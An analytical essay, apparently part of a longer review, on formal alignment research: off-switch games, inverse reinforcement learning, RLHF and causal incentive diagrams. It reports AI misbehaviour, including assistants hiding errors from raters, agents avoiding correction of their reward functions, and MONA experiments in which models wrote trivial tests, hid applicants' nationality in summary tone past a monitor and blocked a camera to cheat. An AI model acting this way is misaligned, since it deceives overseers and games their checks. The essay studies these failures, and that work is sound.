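The streetlight objection is strongest against the claim that a machine will let people switch it off if it is uncertain about what they want. The theorem behind this claim holds if the human understands the stakes better than the robot, makes fewer mistakes, and has a reward function that the robot considers possible. The first two conditions would be harder to meet with a system much more capable than its operators, and a programming error can break the third. So the theory guarantees deference mainly where the danger is smallest. Work on larger games has also moved towards what is easy to measure, such as how many blocks an assistant saves its user from placing.

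The objection is much weaker as a prediction that the field won't correct itself. "The Off-Switch Game" stated its own main limitation, Carey built his counterexample in a closely related model, and Russell co-wrote both "The Off-Switch Game" and the paper that showed how private information weakens its conclusion. The formalism let these researchers say exactly when deference fails. Critics who knew it would fail somewhere hadn't specified when, although MIRI had identified the main reason.

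Laidlaw's group has released its code and models, so a more direct test is now possible. Researchers could train an assistant with a deliberate mistake in its reward or its model of the player, give the player a stop command that the assistant can ignore, and measure how often the assistant obeys as its confidence grows.

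## Can a machine learn what people want from what they do?

The robot in an assistance game learns its owner's wishes by watching him, so it needs a model of how those wishes lead to his actions. Every method that infers rewards from behaviour needs such a model. Researchers have studied what this kind of inference can reveal for more than two decades, and many of their theorems show how it can fail. Critics can cite these theorems as evidence that the approach was a dead end, and defenders can cite them as evidence that it was precise enough for its faults to be proved.

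### Different rewards, same behaviour

The basic problem is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell acknowledged this in 2000, in the paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If the owner's reward for every drink doubles, his favourite stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave a general test for whether ambiguity matters. Let $R^*$ be the true reward function, let $f$ turn a reward function into the data a learner sees, and let $g$ turn it into whatever the engineer wants, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if, for every candidate $R'$,

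$$f(R')=f(R^*)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R')=g(R^*).$$

In words, every reward function that fits the data has to lead to the same answer.

One harmless change is potential shaping. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and replaces $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is 5 when the kettle is hot and 0 otherwise. An owner with the new reward function gets a bonus for heating the kettle and later loses a larger amount, which makes up for discounting. Over a whole run the additions cancel, apart from $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so no policy can change it. Nobody can tell from the owner's behaviour whether he has the new reward function or the original one, and in his own kitchen it makes no difference.

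People's choices reveal more about their preferences when they sometimes make mistakes. A perfectly rational coffee lover makes coffee every morning, whether he likes it slightly more than tea or far more. If a Boltzmann-rational one makes coffee on 88% of mornings, the difference in value, multiplied by $\beta$, is about 2. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their co-authors proved that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's average reward. Neither affects how policies rank in the environment where the learner collected its data. So a learner that correctly models how the coffee lover chooses can rank every policy for his kitchen correctly, although this guarantee can fail in a kitchen that works differently.

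### The man who hates coffee

All this assumes that the learner knows how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner that turns rewards into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi=p(R)$, and has to work out both $p$ and $R$ from it.

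Suppose the owner can make coffee or tea and always makes coffee. Three very different people would do this:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | What he makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Picks the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Makes coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Coffee |

A helpful robot should serve coffee to the first man and tea to the second, and it doesn't matter what it serves the third. Watching them for another year won't help, because all three will go on making coffee. Any reward function fits this behavior, since the third planner makes coffee whatever the reward. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, a robot that serves coffee might lose its owner 2 units of reward every morning. By tossing a coin, it can limit the worst-case expected loss to 1, half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann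 used an earlier theorem to show that no policy can guarantee an expected loss below half the maximum.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. Anyone who has a program for a pair $(p,R)$ can get the policy by running $p$ on $R$, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the pair:

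$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c.$$

Anyone who has the policy can also write down each pair in the table with a few extra lines of code:

$$K(\text{pair in the table})\le K(\pi)+c'.$$

Together these mean that the absurd pairs are at most a small constant more complex than the simplest explanation. Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic account of a person from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back adds only a few symbols, so a description of a biased man who wants coffee is about as simple as one of a man who hates coffee and fails to avoid it in exactly the corresponding way.

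The proof requires a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true pair had the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are wrong, the true pair is about as simple as the absurd ones, and the learner still can't pick it out.

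People do infer one another's wishes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Experimental psychologists rely on one when they pay participants and assume the participants want the money.

Assuming that people choose what they like more often than not rules out the second and third men in the table. But the assumption will be wrong about somebody. An owner who makes coffee after promising his doctor to give it up behaves just like an owner with no regrets. In practice, the impossibility result therefore matters less than how wrong an assumption can be before the learner infers the wrong preferences.

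### How wrong can the model be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. Suppose the learner assumes that behaviour comes from a model $f$, when it really comes from $g$. The core of their definition is that $f$ is robust to this error if

$$f(R_1)=g(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;R_1\equiv R_2.$$

Here $R_2$ is the true reward function and $R_1$ is the one the learner infers. The symbol $\equiv$ can mean that the two have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

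A learner that assumes a person is perfectly rational can infer the wrong preferences if that assumption is even slightly wrong. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best policies as long as, in every situation, the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. It ranks all policies correctly only if its assumptions about the person are right apart from the value of $\beta$, the person's reliability.

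Suppose the owner makes coffee on 60% of mornings, tea on 30% and cocoa on 10%. He likes cocoa almost as much as coffee, but the tin is on a high shelf and he forgets about it. The robot correctly learns that coffee is his favourite. It also concludes that he prefers tea to cocoa, so when the coffee runs out it serves him tea, although he would rather have cocoa.

The condition for finding the best policy allows for many human failings, but it excludes anyone who regularly fails to choose the best option, such as a smoker who wants to stop, and these are often the people who most need help.

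A number in the learner's model might also be slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank policies identically. The paper proves that with any error in the learner's discount factor, however small, the distance between the learned reward function and the true one can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. It describes reward functions that far apart as nearly orthogonal.

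Potential shaping explains why. The additions cancel only when the planner uses the same discount factor that appears in them. If the learner assumed $\gamma$ but someone plans with the owner's true value $\gamma'$, the additions sum to

$$-\Phi(s_0)+(\gamma-\gamma')\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma'^{\,t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

Let $\gamma$ be 0.90 and $\gamma'$ be 0.89, and let $\Phi$ be 1,000 whenever the kettle is hot. To the learner, a reward function with this addition fits the owner's behaviour as well as one without it. But under the owner's true discount factor, the addition is worth 10 for every step the kettle stays hot, while a cup of coffee is worth 1. A robot that maximised this reward function would keep the kettle hot rather than make him a drink.

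Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for small mistakes about how actions change the world. They also showed that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can mislead the learner. For example, if the owner makes coffee on 50.1% of mornings but the robot records 49.9%, the robot infers the opposite preference.

These are worst cases, and some are less alarming than they sound. A learner that favoured small numbers would never add 1,000 for a hot kettle. The owner who makes coffee on 50.1% of mornings barely cares which drink he gets, so the mistake hardly hurts him. The distance is large only because the measure rescales all rewards to the same size. Skalse and Abate concede that their proof about errors in observed behaviour uses reward functions very close to zero everywhere, which are unlikely in practice. A designer could rule out the troublesome reward functions, but would have to be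 sure that the true one was not among them. Skalse and Abate also cite a later study by Lawrence Chan, Critch and Anca Dragan, who found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors, but that better models reduce them. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't establish how often inference goes wrong.

The theorems showed that a wrong $\beta$ is harmless while a wrong discount factor may not be, and that a preference for simple explanations won't help. We couldn't have learned this from common sense, though a critic may wonder why it took so many theorems to confirm that people are irrational, which anyone could have said in 2000. As with the off-switch game, some of the criticism came from within the field. Russell co-wrote both the founding paper and the 2022 study of what reward learning can't identify.

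The timing supports the critics' objection. The main theorems about misspecification appeared between 2022 and 2024, after AI companies had adopted RLHF and when few people still planned to infer human values from recorded behaviour. Proofs that expose a flaw, as these do, are also the least demanding kind of usable result.

### From watching people to asking them

In RLHF, people judge behaviour instead of producing it. In the simple form that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, a person sees two short sequences of behaviour and picks the better one. For a language model, the person usually compares two answers to the same prompt.

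The formula that turns these choices into scores comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If the winning answer has the score $r_w$ and the losing one $r_l$, the probability of that result is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}.$$

This is the formula for the Boltzmann-rational coffee drinker, rearranged for two options. If the scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring answer is chosen 88% of the time.

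Developers train a neural network, the reward model, to assign the recorded choices as high a probability as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice. The penalty is 0.69 if the model scores both answers equally and 0.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

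Comparisons avoid some of the ambiguity of demonstrations. The formula is reversible, so with enough data, the share of people who prefer one sequence to another determines the difference between the two sequences' returns. These differences determine every return up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. People also don't have to be good at producing a result to judge it. But the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified remains. A rater who picks a flattering, false answer may enjoy flattery or may have missed the error, and the recorded choice is the same in both cases.

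*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes RLHF as a special case of a general theory of reward inference that also includes IRL. The paper adds that RLHF can be viewed as an assistance game in which the human's only actions are statements of preference. RLHF keeps the hidden reward function and the noisily rational human, but it lacks the human partner, as Chan noted, and usually drops any explicit uncertainty about the reward. The reward model gives each answer a single number with no margin of error, so uncertainty can't give the system a reason to ask the human what they want.

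Two methods can fit into one theory even if neither came from it. The Bradley–Terry formula is decades older than IRL. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Lambert calls IRL "oddly absent from RLHF practice". In his account, RLHF draws on philosophy, economics, control theory and reinforcement learning, and it uses the optimisation methods of the last without the guarantees. Those guarantees assume a fixed, known reward, whereas a learned reward model is a noisy substitute.

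RLHF needed one idea from reward learning, that of inferring a hidden reward from human choices and then optimising it. It didn't need equilibria, coordinators or the theorems about what behaviour reveals, and the general analysis of what comparisons can identify came five years after the method. RLHF is therefore a partial success for the borrowed formalisms, because engineers have used it on systems with huge numbers of users but didn't need most of the theory.

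The role of preference data has also narrowed. Developers now train models partly on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass tests. Lambert says they use preferences when there is no single correct answer, for example to decide which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. For these tasks, almost all developers still train on pairwise comparisons. Arena, a company known for its public rankings of models, also sells comparison tests to businesses, and its annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, within eight months of the first sales.

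### Raters who see only part of the work

The proof that comparisons reveal the best policy assumes that raters see everything relevant. Lang and colleagues, including Russell, studied what happens when they don't. For example, a user may see an assistant's final answer but not the web pages it read or the commands it ran.

In their model, a sequence of states $s$ produces observations $O(s)$. From these, the human forms a belief about what happened and judges the sequence by its expected return under that belief. RLHF therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$, how good the sequence looks, instead of $G(s)$, how good it is. Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages.

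Suppose installation succeeds 60% of the time, and a success is worth 5. A failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. A user who sees an empty log thinks it 80% likely that the assistant did nothing, which is worth 0, and 20% likely that it hid a failure. The user therefore values an empty log at −1.2. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one Lang and colleagues describe.

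| Assistant's policy | True value | Value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show any error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Install and hide any error | 0.6 | 2.52 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −1.2 |

RLHF selects the second policy, although the first is better. The user suspects that an empty log may hide a failure, but the suspicion is too weak to remove the advantage of hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error in the user's judgment:

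$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)),\qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

The user may overestimate or underestimate the assistant's work, so a policy's apparent value is its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If a worse policy looks at least as good as the best one, it must have a larger average overestimate than the best policy, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

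*Deceptive inflation* is when the assistant makes the user overestimate its performance more, for example by hiding errors. *Overjustification* is when it makes the user underestimate its performance less, but performs worse as a result. Suppose the user thinks a short success message is as likely to follow a hidden failure as a real success. A success worth 5 then looks worth −0.5. The assistant gets a better rating by printing a long log that proves its success, even if having to read the log makes the success worth 1 less to the user. Lang and colleagues proved that when observations depend deterministically on what happened, any suboptimal policy that RLHF selects shows at least one of these behaviours.

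One remedy is to model what the rater can see. If the developer knows exactly how raters form their beliefs, the raters' choices sometimes determine the return up to a constant. In other cases, no number of further comparisons can remove the remaining ambiguity, which can be large enough to make the learned policy arbitrarily bad. Small experiments showed that modelling the rater's limited view can improve results, but a developer rarely knows what thousands of raters believe about events they didn't see.

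Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, led by Denison and Wen respectively, as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour of this kind also emerges in language models when raters see only part of the work or have little time. They also cite OpenAI's report on o1, which found that the model sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important.

This comes close to a diagnosis that predicts a failure, though the basic failure wasn't new. By 2017, human raters had misjudged what a simulated robot hand was doing. The theorem shows that even careful raters can misjudge a model's behavior, and that the same incentive produces both concealment and needless displays of effort. The prediction about displays of effort is less obvious, and researchers could test it by varying how much of a model's work the raters see and measuring how much the model pads its reports.

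### Does anyone have a reward function?

IRL, assistance games and RLHF all assume that a single reward function can represent a person's preferences. The usual justification is a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which shows that someone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as though they were maximising the average of a single number. Two of the axioms are that the person can compare any two options, and that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Lambert argues that the data used for RLHF satisfy essentially none of the axioms. People's preferences change while they are labelling, depend on how the question is worded, and are sometimes circular.

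The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose raters prefer a funny answer to a thorough one, the thorough one to a brief one, and the brief one to the funny one, each time by 70% to 30%. No three scores can reproduce this. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, so the reward model represents the raters as indifferent even though they have a clear preference in each pair.

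*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) raises a deeper objection, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function ranks all outcomes on one scale, so if Berlin is right, no such function can represent human values completely. A designer could instead keep several scores and rule out only the options that are worse than another on every score. But the machine must still choose among the remaining options, and Spizzirri thinks it would then have to weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time.

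Spizzirri also uses David Hume's observation that facts alone never establish what ought to be. A defender of assistance games can reply that they don't try to derive values from facts, because they assume that the human has a utility function and use behaviour only to estimate it. Spizzirri answers that this moves the gap between facts and values into the assumption, which is itself a claim about values.

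He is right about that, but Armstrong and Mindermann had already made the point within the formal theory. They described their result as an instance of Hume's problem and concluded that every learner needs some normative assumption. Critics therefore have to show that this particular assumption does harm, since any alternative would need one too. Berlin's argument isn't enough to show that, because people still have to act when their values conflict, and some of their choices are better than others. For a narrow task such as comparing two summaries, a single score may be an adequate approximation.

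Spizzirri's point about changing concepts is harder to answer. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. People now need to distinguish between clear explanations and faithful ones, which nobody had in mind when writing the specification. An assistance-game robot can't learn this distinction unless the set of possible rewards $\Theta$ contained it from the start.

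He limits his conclusion to specifications that have stopped changing and accepts RLHF for bounded tools that people monitor from outside. Developers can keep updating a specification by collecting new comparisons and retraining, but this only corrects faults that raters notice. If raters can't tell a faithful explanation from a merely convincing one, retraining on their new comparisons will reward the convincing one again.

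## Have causal diagrams of incentives led to safer training?

Causal incentive analysis is meant to address faults that raters can't see. The designer looks for an objective under which the bad behaviour would earn the system nothing, so that training wouldn't reinforce it even if nobody could detect it. The method uses causal influence diagrams. Decision analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people choose well, but *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used them to predict what a machine-learning system would do if it optimised a given objective.

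### Reading incentives off a graph

The analyst draws a causal diagram with a decision node $D$ and a utility node $U$, then picks a variable $X$ and asks whether the agent could gain by influencing it. If so, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$.

The formal definition imagines that the agent could choose its effect on $X$ separately from its effect on everything else. Let $X_d$ be the value $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ took that value while the agent's actual decision determined the rest. Given what the agent observes, $o$, the incentive exists if for some $d$ every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

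$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid o].$$

The analyst doesn't have to calculate these averages. Everitt, Carey and their co-authors proved that a graph allows the incentive exactly when it contains a directed path

$$D\dashrightarrow X\dashrightarrow U.$$

The first half of the path means that the agent can affect $X$, and the second half means that $X$ affects the agent's utility. If a diagram has no such path, it rules the incentive out, whatever the probabilities are. A path shows only that some set of probabilities would create the incentive, and the real probabilities may not.

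There is a *response incentive* on a variable $X$ if every optimal policy would sometimes make a different decision $D$ were $X$ different. To test for one, the analyst deletes the arrows into $D$ from observations that carry no useful information, then looks for a directed path from $X$ to $D$. A designer would want an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, but not on a person's race.

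Suppose a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the grade, and gender affects neither. The analyst can delete the arrow from gender to the prediction, but a path still runs from race through the school to the prediction. Every optimal predictor therefore responds to race, even though race is not an input. The university can remove the path by removing the school from the model's inputs, but the predictions will be less accurate.

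These definitions corrected earlier ones. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) had asked which variables an agent might have an incentive to observe or control. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) found that the 2019 concepts overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy. For example, a website that recommends posts might benefit if its users arrived with more predictable tastes, but it can't change the tastes they arrive with.

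### A recommender that changes its users

The recommender is also the main example in *Agent Incentives*. It chooses posts for a user and earns utility from her clicks. Her original opinions affect the recommender's model of her, which affects the posts it chooses. The posts affect her clicks both directly and by changing her opinions. Because of this second effect, the recommender may have an incentive to change what she thinks. For instance, it might show her posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user is easier to predict.

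As an example of what could go wrong, suppose the recommender can fill a user's week with 100 balanced posts or 100 inflammatory ones, and the inflammatory ones make the user angrier.

| Posts | Clicks if her opinions stayed the same | Clicks after the posts affect her |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 | 50 |
| Inflammatory | 40 | 65 |

A recommender that maximises a user's actual clicks chooses the inflammatory posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of her original preferences. Changes in her opinions then have no effect on the reward, so the diagram no longer has a path from the posts through her opinions to the reward, and the recommender chooses the balanced posts. It still has an incentive to control predicted clicks, which is desirable because this makes it look for posts she likes.

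In this example, the redesign loses the company 15 clicks and requires engineers to build a second model. That model must predict what she would have clicked before the recommender influenced her. Her ordinary click history reflects the effect of earlier posts, so training the model on it can bring back the old incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the site offered it by itself. The new objective also gives the recommender no credit for improving her taste, for example by introducing her to music she comes to like only after several hearings.

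Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that her opinions are safe. If she would have clicked on 60 of the inflammatory posts from the start, the redesigned recommender still shows them to her and makes her angrier. The definition deliberately excludes side effects like this. It covers a system that gains by changing her opinions but not one that changes them incidentally, since only the first has an incentive to find better ways to change them.

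### Designs against reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applied the path test to reward tampering. In its main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. People want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially gives reward for rocks by mistake. It has one parameter for rocks and one for diamonds, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The agent can flip a parameter by stepping on its tile. If the agent visits the user, the user sets both parameters correctly.

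A standard reinforcement learner maximises

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta_t$ is whatever reward function is in force at time $t$. A path runs from the agent's action through $\Theta_t$ to its reward. The best plan is to set both parameters to $+1$ and collect everything.

One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite their own code, is to have the agent judge its plans at time $k$ by the reward function it has then:

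$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Rewriting the reward function no longer raises the agent's score directly. But the agent may still protect its reward function if it foresees that a later version of itself will act on the later one. If the present function mistakenly rewards rocks, a later version that collects diamonds would score worse by that function, so the agent avoids the user to prevent a correction. In the graph, a path still runs from the agent's action through the later reward function to its later actions and the reward. The path disappears if the agent plans on the false assumption that its present reward function will govern all its future actions.

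The reward-tampering paper compares these designs with two others:

| What the agent maximises | Remaining incentive | Best plan in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever reward it receives | Change the reward function | Set both parameters to $+1$, collect rocks and diamonds |
| Its current reward function, foreseeing changes | Preserve the reward function | Avoid the user, collect rocks |
| Its current reward function, ignoring future changes | None | Accept correction, collect diamonds |
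| The user's true reward function, which it has to learn | Get better information about it | Visit the user, collect diamonds |
| The reward function it predicts would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Get better information about that function | Collect diamonds |

Assistance games are one example of the design in which an agent learns the user's true reward function. The agent plans ahead for what the user may say, but if its model of the user is wrong, it can still dismiss a genuine correction. An incentive to get better information can also be harmful, since an agent could interrogate the user by force.

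The design with no remaining incentive assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward for each moment depends only on the state at that moment. If other people could read the reward function, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate. The design that foresees changes also needs the reward function to reveal nothing about how the world works, or the agent might tamper with it to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues think these assumptions would be easy to miss without a causal model. This seems right, and it illustrates the defence that formal work brings assumptions into view.

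An agent can also give the reward function false information without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens, and collect reward for them. One solution is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs instead of from the camera image. The agent then gains nothing by faking the image, because it knows the diamonds are fake. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$, so a reward function made for one would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other.

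Reading a machine's beliefs is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, Alice's hard problem in Wentworth's story. The borrowed formalism led researchers to that problem instead of letting them avoid it, and showed what a solution would be good for.

The table gives the plans of ideal agents. Everitt and colleagues left building and testing practical algorithms to later work. They analyzed whether the training objective rewards tampering, but not whether a trained model might acquire aims of its own, and they assumed that somebody else would work out how to write a good reward function.

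### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) at Google DeepMind and used these diagrams to analyse it. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, is one of the two researchers on whom Soares loosely based his imagined opponent. MONA aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through two or more steps that work only in combination.

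Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for later rewards too, so an early step that earns nothing by itself can receive credit for preparing a later trick. MONA gives the action credit only for

$$r_i^{I}+r_i^{A},$$

where $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^{A}$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action will be later, but has to do so without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, provided that the overseer can see why each step helps.

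In the diagram for ordinary training, paths run from an action through every later state and reward. Farquhar and colleagues used the path criterion to prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive on the current state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not on later states or rewards. The agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, but not by arranging to mislead the overseer later.

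They describe the redesigned recommender as a special case of MONA in which the environment gives no reward and predicted clicks replace the overseer's approval. But they present the theorem as formalising an observation about short-sighted training, and they say that Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents" had a similar aim. An engineer could also have made an agent short-sighted without a causal diagram, by setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. The diagrams made the safety claim precise, but saying they produced the method would give them too much credit.

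### Three tests and a failed fourth

The researchers tested MONA in three settings where they knew cheating was possible, and gave both methods the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem.

The test-writing score counted for a tenth as much as the code score. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1, and that the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. The total is then 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary training reinforces writing trivial tests. With MONA, writing either kind earns 0.1, so the reward does not favour trivial tests.

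After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less of the reward measured during training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The group had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because Gemini was already too good at such problems to leave much room for improvement. The experiment shows that the incentive can produce this kind of cheating, but not how common it is in normal training.

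In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The group built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that didn't use nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

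The MONA agent scored about that much. The ordinary agent scored more, which it could do only by using nationality, but it hardly ever triggered the monitor that checked for this. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. Given a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described her finances favourably when she was Welsh and doubtfully when she was English. When the group swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

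The monitor may have mattered less than this suggests. In one run, the group accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid nationality. The group thinks the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The result is still good evidence that rewarding outcomes can produce a hidden code, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding.

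The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects this. But the agent earns 1 point for every box it pushes into the hole, so it scores higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated how often each agent cheated from data that the DeepMind group had released:

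| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did what people wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm what the released data contain, but Heath didn't repeat the training that produced them. In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating. This matters because a method could otherwise appear to work just by keeping the agent from discovering how to cheat.

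The group also built a fourth setting, which it left out of the main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each knew the most it could usefully pay. Ordinary training rewarded them for taking turns to win for a penny. They tried several ways of coordinating, including encoding their limits in the size of their opening bids, but always returned to bidding up to those limits, just as they did under MONA. The group attributed this to its training setup. The incentive to coordinate was there but the behaviour didn't last, so even a correct diagram may not predict what an agent learns.

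### What short-sightedness costs

An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't understand. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who only later recognised that it was brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have discouraged it. In Go this would only do harm, because the rules define winning perfectly. But when the reward may be wrong, a strange strategy that scores well could be brilliant or could exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which.

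Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best policy if the approval correctly measures the future value of every action. This offers limited reassurance, because an overseer who could value every action correctly would already know how to do the task. They also proved that if approval is based on how well an expert would do from each point onward, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In January 2025, the group advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, because it thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. It intended the method for much more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

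An engineer might want to reduce this drawback by basing approval on what actually happens. The group tried a version of this in the loan setting, giving the agent's summary to a separate, frozen model and calculating approval from that model's loan decision. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone made the frozen model's decisions depend on the applicant's nationality, even though the model wasn't told it. The path test explains this result, because a new path ran from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval, so the agent could again gain by influencing a later step. If the overseer instead bases approval entirely on the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

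Approval therefore has to come from a prediction, and predictions contain errors. When the group added random noise to the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent could still perform well without cheating, but only by planning over more steps. Planning further ahead also made cheating more likely. When the group made the camera harder to block, the agent could safely plan further ahead, but an engineer facing an unknown trick wouldn't know how many steps the trick takes.

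Heath replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what people wanted only 11.9% of the time. This doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task may also fail to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and longer training might make the agent competent or lead it to cheat. Heath also ran most versions only once.

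### Does the streetlight charge hold?

The results depend on the designer having drawn the right graph. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the designer often creates the relevant causes. An engineer who removes later rewards from MONA's training signal knows they are gone. But a designer has to discover how posts change a reader's opinions. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so she can't use it to determine whether a remaining path is a serious danger or a minor nuisance.

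The charge is stronger where the trick fits inside one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA doesn't prevent this, nor does it prevent a chatbot from flattering its user in a single reply. A designer can make the steps smaller so that an overseer can check each one, but nobody knows how small they must be for a system far more capable than its overseer.

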